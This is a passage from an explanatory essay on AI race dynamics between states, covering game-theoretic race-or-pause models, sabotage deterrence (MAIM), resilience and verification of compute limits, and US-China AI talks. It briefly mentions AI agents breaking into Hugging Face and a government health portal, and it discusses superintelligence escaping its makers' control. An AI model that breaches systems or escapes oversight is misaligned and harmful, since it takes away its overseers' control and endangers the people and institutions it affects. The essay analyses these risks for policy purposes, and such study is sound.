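| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of each other's progress raises the danger because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to reduce its safety. If the leader has safety s and is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can overtake it only by setting its own safety below s − Δ. A runner-up that accepts defeat can expect a payoff of s × (1 − e), so the leader can discourage a challenge by keeping s no higher than Δ/e. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3, which gives it a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

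But extra teams can make the contest slightly safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. If µ is 4 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

The model's result about information need not conflict with the history of the missile gap, when better information might have restrained the United States. In the model, everyone is already racing, and information affects only how careless they are. Learning that a rival isn't racing at all could keep a race from starting.

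### When it pays to pause

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than the victory of a fully hated rival. Roussel and colleagues drop this limit in their May 2026 model, in which two states each choose to race or to pause and take full precautions. A state that pauses can still win. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

The model has four variables. The capability gap, Δ, is the front-runner's lead. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1, and a state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely. The harm from losing control, C, falls on both states, whichever one caused it. The greater the technological uncertainty, σ, the less the result depends on capability.

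If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the racer's odds of winning by exp(B), where B = 0.15/σ. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, a state does at least as well by pausing when

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−B)) × Q − 1.

If the rival races, the condition is

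C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(B) − 1) × Q − 1.

Comparing C with these limits for both states gives four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable result is that both states race. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable, so the result depends on what each expects the other to do. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses while the laggard races, because the laggard sees a small chance to overtake a careful leader.

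A clear lead can remove the trust problem. Suppose W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If the states are equal, whether they race depends on trust when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. If the front-runner instead has an 88% chance of winning on even terms, both states race when C is below about 1.4, only the laggard races when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, and both pause above that. The front-runner can take precautions because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard's small chance of victory isn't worth the risk when C is high enough.

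### Two equal states

In a simplified case, two equal states each choose whether to race or pause, and the winner takes all, so a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0. If a state wins by racing, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that lowers each state's payoff by C. If one state pauses while the other races, the pausing state wins 10% of the time. The table gives one state's expected payoff.

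| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.15C = 0.1 − 0.135C |
| State races | 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C) = 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C = 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, pausing is better when 0.5 > 0.765 − 0.135C, which means C must be above 0.265/0.135, or about 2. If the rival races, pausing is better when 0.1 − 0.135C > 0.425 − 0.15C, which means C must be above 0.325/0.015, or about 22.

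If C is below 2, racing is a state's best choice whatever its rival does. The states are then in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race although both would be better off if neither did. If C is between 2 and 22, each state prefers to do what the other does, so whether they race depends on whether they trust each other to pause. Above 22, pausing is better whatever the rival does.

The upper limit is high because a state that pauses alone lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 13.5%, while its own chance of a safe win drops from 42.5% to 10%. If caution slows the state less, so that it still wins 30% of the time when it pauses, the same calculation gives limits of about 0.9 and 2.8. The speed a state loses by being careful can therefore matter as much as the severity of a catastrophe.

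In the middle range, pausing can be a state's better choice even if it isn't certain that its rival will pause. With the original 10% figure, pausing is better if the state thinks its rival is at least 14% likely to pause when C is 10, or at least about 67% likely when C is 3.

Nobody can measure C. If it is 10, going from a safe loss to catastrophe is ten times as bad as going from winning to a safe loss. Someone who expects catastrophe to mean human extinction and a safe loss to mean a lost trade advantage would choose a very high number. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Rendall and colleagues quote from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, implies a C of zero or less. In this model, an official who believed the slogan would race.

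### What the payoffs leave out

The 15% risk is a rough guess that Roussel and colleagues base on expert surveys, including one in which between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. If the risk were 5% and the chances of winning stayed the same, the limits in the simplified case would rise from 2 and 22 to about 8 and 75. At 30%, they would fall to about 0.5 and 8. The model also assumes that full precautions remove the risk, which may make pausing look better than it is.

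The winner's advantage is another guess, and it depends on premise 3. If a safe loss were worth 0.3 instead of 0, because the loser kept its nuclear deterrent and could catch up, the limits would fall to about 1.1 and 15. An official who doubts that superintelligence would be decisive therefore has less reason to race.

Both states in the model also assign the same value to C, the harm from a catastrophe. If one government puts C at 1 and the other puts it at 10, the first will race whatever the other does. The second would prefer a mutual pause, but its best reply is to race too, so one government that dismisses the danger can be enough to start a race.

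Roussel and colleagues list several other gaps in the model. Real states choose repeatedly over years and can slow down without stopping. A state that loses the race may still build its own superintelligence, which carries its own risk. Leaders also have to win elections, which can reward short-term choices that are bad for the country. The model also has no separate payoff for war, although a race could end in one before anybody wins.

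Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived value of C is rising, so a pause may be closer to states' interests than most people assume. Their evidence is mixed. They cite warnings from researchers, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. But most of the government measures they mention date from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration began describing safety rules as obstacles to winning.

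### Being overtaken, going to war and losing control

One of the three risks of racing that Rendall and colleagues identify is that a rival may overtake the state that started the race. Katzke and Futerman add that if security is too tight for spies to steal the results of an American superintelligence project, China may feel that it has to attack the project before it succeeds. They also warn that tight security could drive away researchers and concentrate the work in a few places that are easier to bomb.

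Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can avoid a serious risk of war in only three cases. The first is if its nuclear-armed rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the state has no race to win. The second is if it hides the project, which is hard when the work needs huge data centres and a lot of electricity. The third is if its rivals think they can still win, but then the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety. A rival might attack without nuclear weapons, using cyber attacks or conventional missiles to try to destroy enough data centres to remove the lead, and hope that the war stayed limited.

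Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a government would start such a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless computing. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. A race could also cause war indirectly. Because AI is harder to count than missiles, each side might enter a crisis believing it was stronger. A weaker state might also let machines decide when to launch its nuclear weapons.

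The third risk is loss of control, and Katzke and Futerman use premise 3 as evidence against the argument. A machine that could defeat the armed forces of a superpower could also defeat those of the country that built it, so strategists who expect superintelligence to be more decisive should also be more afraid of losing control of it. For one state to gain a decisive lead, AI would probably have to improve very quickly, since slow progress would give others time to catch up or interfere. Control is also hardest when improvement is fast, because methods that worked on one generation of machines may fail on the next within weeks.

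Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the pace of AI development, each generation of models is replaced in half the time, so safety researchers have half as long to study it or use it in their own work. Many safety methods also depend on someone being willing to stop, since a test that reveals a dangerous model is of little use to a state that will release it anyway.

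Even an obedient AI could be dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a small group could misuse it, rivals could start a war to stop it, rapid change could overwhelm institutions, and people could gradually hand over so many decisions that they no longer governed themselves. Katzke and Futerman are especially worried about misuse by a small group, because whoever controlled a superintelligence within the United States would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over its rivals, and could use that advantage to seize power.

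### Disputed payoffs

For these reasons, Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence presents states with a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the best response to a rival that races, but not to one that holds back. On these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least about an 11% chance that its rival will too. This result depends mostly on the 10, and someone who thought the dangers were smaller would choose a lower number.

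Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. They say that only the order of the payoffs matters.

Even after these changes, the table alone gives a cautious government no reason to hold back, because racing is never worse for a state than holding back and is better if its rival races. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't lower the payoff for racing alone to account for the risk of catastrophe, though a lone racer could also lose control. Even a small reduction would make holding back the best reply to a rival that held back, which would turn the situation into a trust dilemma.

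### Whether control may prove tractable

Defenders of racing can answer that developers may learn to control superintelligence well before anyone builds it. Better models give safety researchers more realistic systems to study, and AI may eventually do much of the safety research itself. Slowing AI development would then slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this, but reply that better models won't by themselves produce laws, treaties or trust between governments, which take time.

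With these payoffs, cutting the risk from 15% to 5% makes racing the best choice over a much wider range of C. A government with good evidence that control was easy would therefore have a much better case for racing, at least if it could avoid a war. Nobody has such evidence yet, and techniques that work on today's models may not work on a machine that understands those techniques better than its makers do.

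### Whether a careful leader is safer

A second reply is that someone will build superintelligent AI, so it should be a careful state. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could use part of its lead to work on safety at the critical moment.

In a simplified case, racing can make the world safer if the state that races is more careful than its rival. Suppose a careful state's win carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, a careless rival's carries 15%, and the rival is certain to race. If the careful state races and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 15% = 10%. If it pauses and the rival then has a 90% chance of succeeding, the risk is 0.9 × 15% = 13.5%. But care takes time, and if that delay cut the careful state's chance of winning to 20%, the overall risk from racing would be 13%, barely lower than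 from pausing.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the safer choice depends on how the rival responds. The US government believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead, assuming its restraint had no effect on the 20%. If restraint reduced that chance to less than 10%, holding back would be safer.

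Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think that scenario is unrealistic, because a state that races gives its rival a reason to race too. Rendall and colleagues doubt the part of Aschenbrenner's plan in which the United States slows down after gaining a lead. A government that has spent years treating safety as a handicap might not slow down, and the plan also requires China to wait peacefully while the United States pulls ahead.

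Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as letting the wish to be first drive a state's main decisions about AI. A state that kept a lead but was really prepared to give it up for the sake of safety would hardly be racing in that sense. It would be hard to convince a rival of this, because the rival can see the lead but not the intention.

### Whether anyone could trust a pause

A third reply is that states can't verify a pause, so an honest state would stop while its rival carried on in secret. Katzke and Futerman answer that verification doesn't have to be perfect, since a state in a trust dilemma wants to cheat only if it expects the other to. They also think large data centres would be easy to see, but concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips.

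The quality of verification a government needs again depends on C. A government that puts C at 10 could accept poor monitoring, because it needs to be only 14% confident its rival will pause. One that puts C at 3 would want much stronger assurance, and one that puts it below 2 would cheat even if it knew its rival would pause. Inspections can't make such a government want to pause, though penalties for cheating might.

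Early detection would also make it much less risky for a state to pause first, because it could respond if a rival deceived it. In the simplified case, a state that pauses never responds to a racing rival, so it wins only 10% of the time. If it discovered the cheating within weeks and resumed its own work, it might win 30% of the time or more.

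## Strategies other than racing

A government that takes superintelligence seriously but doesn't want to race for it must still deal with rivals that might. It can threaten to sabotage their projects, prepare to survive if they succeed, or negotiate limits for both sides. Some defenders of racing suggest that democracies could instead seek safety by getting ahead first and then offering their rivals terms.

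### Threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call deterrence by sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Under MAIM, a state considering a bid for sole control of superintelligence would expect rivals to disable its project before it succeeded, which should discourage it from trying.

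A rival would respond in stages, first by spying and then by using secret cyber attacks to spoil training runs. If those failed, it might openly attack a data centre's cooling system or power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to explain these steps to each other in advance. They also want large data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

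MAIM assumes that AI projects are easy to damage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that frontier data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, and that security at most laboratories is lax. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence only in part. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, so the attacked state needs weapons that survive and has to know who attacked. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, and the threat can work even if the rival never learns who carried it out. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states could agree on something easier to verify.

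In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr considers this difference a weakness. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first.

The record of sabotage is mixed. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war, but Iran continued to enrich uranium. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger nuclear programme in secret. Neither Iran nor Iraq could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the United States and China could.

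### Hidden progress and unclear red lines

A state can sabotage a project in time only if it knows how far the project has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons to doubt that it would know. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much; DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised officials in Washington. A breakthrough could also come too fast for intelligence agencies to interpret. The work is hard to follow because the United States alone has at least a dozen laboratories working on frontier models. And a spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal it too, so both sides have reason to hide their work.

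Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. American agencies might take chips meant for a national cloud service as evidence of a bid for superintelligence, or miss a new design that gives China the lead. If real bids are rare, most alarms may be false. Suppose that one in 100 large AI projects is a real bid, and that an agency recognises a real bid 90% of the time but also suspects 5% of ordinary projects. For every 100 projects, it would raise an average of 0.9 true alarms and about five false ones, so about 85% of its alarms would be false.

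Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any contest for superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least encourages states to accept inspections. They are right that rivals would spy on each other and prepare sabotage even without it. But threatening to attack visible projects also gives states a reason to hide them, which could make the false alarms worse.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the proposed red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, lists unclear red lines among the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. They add that vague threats can work too. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyber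 attack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

Full automation is a clear idea, but a state may approach it gradually. A rival that watched Claude's share of Anthropic's research grow, for example, would have to decide when to strike. Even METR's researchers, who worked inside Anthropic, could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign intelligence agency would probably know much less.

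Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubt that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Threatening such an attack won't deter a rival that doesn't believe the threat, and if the rival does believe it, the result could be what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

They also object that a state whose project is sabotaged loses little more than it would by giving the project up. Suppose that a project costs 1 and success is worth 100. If sabotage works 95% of the time, the project still has an expected gain of 0.05 × 100 − 1 = 4. The project would have an expected loss only if sabotage worked more than 99% of the time or destroyed more than the project itself.

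Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and it might choose safer methods if rivals threatened only the most dangerous ones. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM could delay a rival, but a much weaker argument that it could stop one.

### Preparing to come second

In nuclear strategy, to ride out an attack means to absorb it and respond afterwards. A country that can do this doesn't have to launch its missiles at the first radar warning, which may be false. In the 1950s RAND analysts led by Albert Wohlstetter warned that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy much of the American bomber force on the ground. Missile submarines and hardened silos later made such an attack far less attractive.

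In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this idea to AGI. They argue that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first state to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, is a serious danger to the United States. They propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces as those forces change. The strategy aims to avoid a disaster however AI develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

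Riding out would make premise 3 of the military argument false. If American missile submarines, isolated command networks and power stations could survive a more advanced opponent, being second would be unpleasant but not fatal. A better outcome for the loser also gives both states less reason to race, as in the game with two equal states.

Mazarr proposes a similar strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also offer some transparency about its own AI development, gather better intelligence on foreign AI, and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, which includes spreading out data centres, improving cyber security and training people to carry on when systems fail.

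Such defences are especially useful against covert sabotage. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the Rideout strategy, distinguishes three ways to avert an attack on an AI project: making the attack likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and offering the rival something for holding back. Retaliation is hard when a state can't tell who caused a fault in a data centre, but a backup works regardless of who caused it.

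Resilience can also help a country that never faces such an attack. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that a modest advantage in coping with AI accidents can grow into a decisive one. For example, if AI helped two equal economies to grow by 5% a year, but accidents reduced one's growth to 4%, the other would be 21% larger after 20 years.

The main objection is that change could come much faster than Mazarr expects. He assumes that superintelligence will emerge in many small steps, unevenly across fields, and that its discoveries will take years to become weapons or products. If an intelligence explosion sped up research a hundredfold, ten years of ordinary research would take about five weeks, and no government could rebuild its defences in that time. Resilience would also be a poor defence against a superintelligence that had escaped its makers' control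 and was looking for gaps.

Mazarr replies that his strategy includes "shock absorbers" in case a sudden crisis does occur. They would help against cyber attacks and drones, but couldn't be relied on against weapons nobody had foreseen. Most of the money would still be well spent if an intelligence explosion never came, since a power grid that can survive an AI's cyber attack can probably survive a human one.

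Resilience also conflicts with the other strategies. Hidden and well-defended data centres are harder to sabotage, so Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening that looks like a drastic escalation. Such data centres are also harder to inspect, which would make an agreement harder to verify.

### Calls for a ban or a slower pace

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last at least until there was strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The statement doesn't name an enforcer or set a threshold for what counts as superintelligence. Because researchers disagree so much, a consensus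 on safety might take decades.

Other proposals concern the speed of development. Employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei followed in September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally.

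Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. Coordination is harder, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. American competitors that agreed to hold back their products might also break antitrust law unless the government permitted it. The White House Accord doesn't limit the pace of development.

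### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement between governments would need a rule that inspectors could check. Compute is the easiest thing to limit, because large-scale training requires many specialised chips and few companies can make the best ones.

Governments would first have to find the chips. They could register each chip when it left the factory and track its owner. They could also check roughly where a chip was by having it reply to coded messages from a computer at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres from that computer.

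Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally record the parameters they are processing. The owner would also keep an account of each training run. Inspectors could repeat a small part of the run and check whether it produced the recorded result.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a country had a million registered chips and used 10,000 of them for a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of those 10,000 about 95% of the time. But sampling can't find chips that aren't on the register, so a single secret data centre could defeat the scheme.

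The size of data centre needed would depend on the limit. If a treaty limited training to 10²⁴ operations, a thousand chips, each sustaining 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could reach the limit in 23 days. They would need about 1.5 megawatts of electricity, no more than a medium-sized factory uses. A higher limit would be easier to enforce, but it would allow more capable models.

The limit would also have to keep falling. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, after five years the same 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 243 times as many today. Reinforcement learning is another problem because much of it consists of running a model on practice tasks, which can look a lot like serving customers.

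In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in an arms control "dead zone", because civilian and military AI are often identical and inspections intrusive enough to distinguish them might reveal military and commercial secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets.

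The cartel could make ordinary military AI easier to monitor. It would do less about superintelligence, since a civilian system that can design any weapon is dangerous even if it isn't labeled military.

The strongest objection to agreed limits is that a state that cheated could gain a decisive lead while honest states held back. Supporters can reply that a secret project would have fewer chips and researchers than an open one, and would have to stay secret for years. This reply weakens as training comes to need fewer chips. Using a mathematical model, Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that shared dangers, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

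### The three families compared

| | Threatened sabotage | Resilience | Agreed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build superintelligence | accepts | accepts that it may be possible | accepts |
| 2. It may come soon enough to matter | accepts | prepares for it without relying on a date | accepts |
| 3. It would bring decisive power | accepts | doubts this and tries to prevent it | doesn't depend on it |
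| 4. A state can get there first and stay ahead | rejects, because rivals would intervene | doesn't depend on it | doesn't depend on it |
| 5. A rival will build it anyway | accepts, unless threats deter the rival | prepares for the possibility | rejects, if both sides can agree |
| 6. The winner could control it | doubts | doesn't rely on it | rejects for now |
| If timelines prove long | states must keep threats credible and avoid false alarms for decades | most defences remain useful | there is time to build verification, but limits must keep tightening |

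Resilience depends least on an accurate forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. If it is 40 years away, a government that has strengthened its hospitals and power grid will have wasted little. Sabotage is the riskiest policy to maintain for that long, because even a 1% yearly chance of a mistaken attack means about a 33% chance of at least one over 40 years. If superintelligence is only two years away, the strategies may rank differently, since neither a stronger grid nor a full inspection system would be ready.

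### A coalition that leads and then sets terms

Some defenders of racing also want an agreement, but only after their own side has gained a lead. Amodei described such an "entente strategy" in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and limit its rivals' access to chips. It would then use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. Leopold Aschenbrenner likewise expected that China would be more willing to make a deal once it saw that it had lost.

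The argument for this order is that a treaty needs an enforcer. A coalition with the best AI could offer medicines and cheap energy to states that accepted inspections, and could better detect cheating. Countries that trusted neither superpower might also prefer rules made by several democracies to rules made by one.

The plan depends on premises 4 and 6, because the coalition has to keep its lead and control its own AI. The rival also has to wait for the offer, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. The coalition's lead may be too small to win concessions, or so large that it frightens the rival into attacking.

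The United States tried something similar in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative at the United Nations, proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected inspections on American terms, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

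A coalition with a large lead in superintelligence might have a stronger position than Baruch did. The American monopoly in 1946 consisted of a few bombs, and Soviet spies had already stolen much of the design. But China would have the same reason to refuse that the Soviet Union had. An agreement that locks in the leader's advantage can look worse to the follower than another few years of racing.

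Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in the same collection. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI when states can't tell how far their rivals have got, and that a faster, more transparent race might shorten it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies in his own chapter that speed already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends heavily on transparency, which racing states have good reason to avoid.

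By September 2026, Amodei was calling for slower development of frontier AI and global cooperation. A coalition could in principle slow down and keep its lead, but only if its rivals also slowed down or were far behind. With Chinese models only months behind American ones, the coalition would need the Chinese government's agreement early.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to limit what either side builds. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese spokesman announced an "intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence". TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

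At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI and set up an incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the two leaders agreed to use the American term, but China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Since the American term officially covers all AI, neither name commits the governments to discuss machines smarter than people.

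InfoCom notes that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and left unclear which incidents would justify its use and what each side would share. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* described what the channel would need. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two sides would then have to agree on a threshold for warnings, and would probably need technical staff to handle the warnings.

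The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In 2026 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia said one had breached a government health data portal. If such an agent entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might take it for an American attack. A quick warning could help if Beijing believed it. Under MAIM the warning would be harder to believe, because a state secretly sabotaging its rival would also want to call the damage an accident.

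On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due on 17 November. It remains unclear whether the exchange took place by the end of the month.

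Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.
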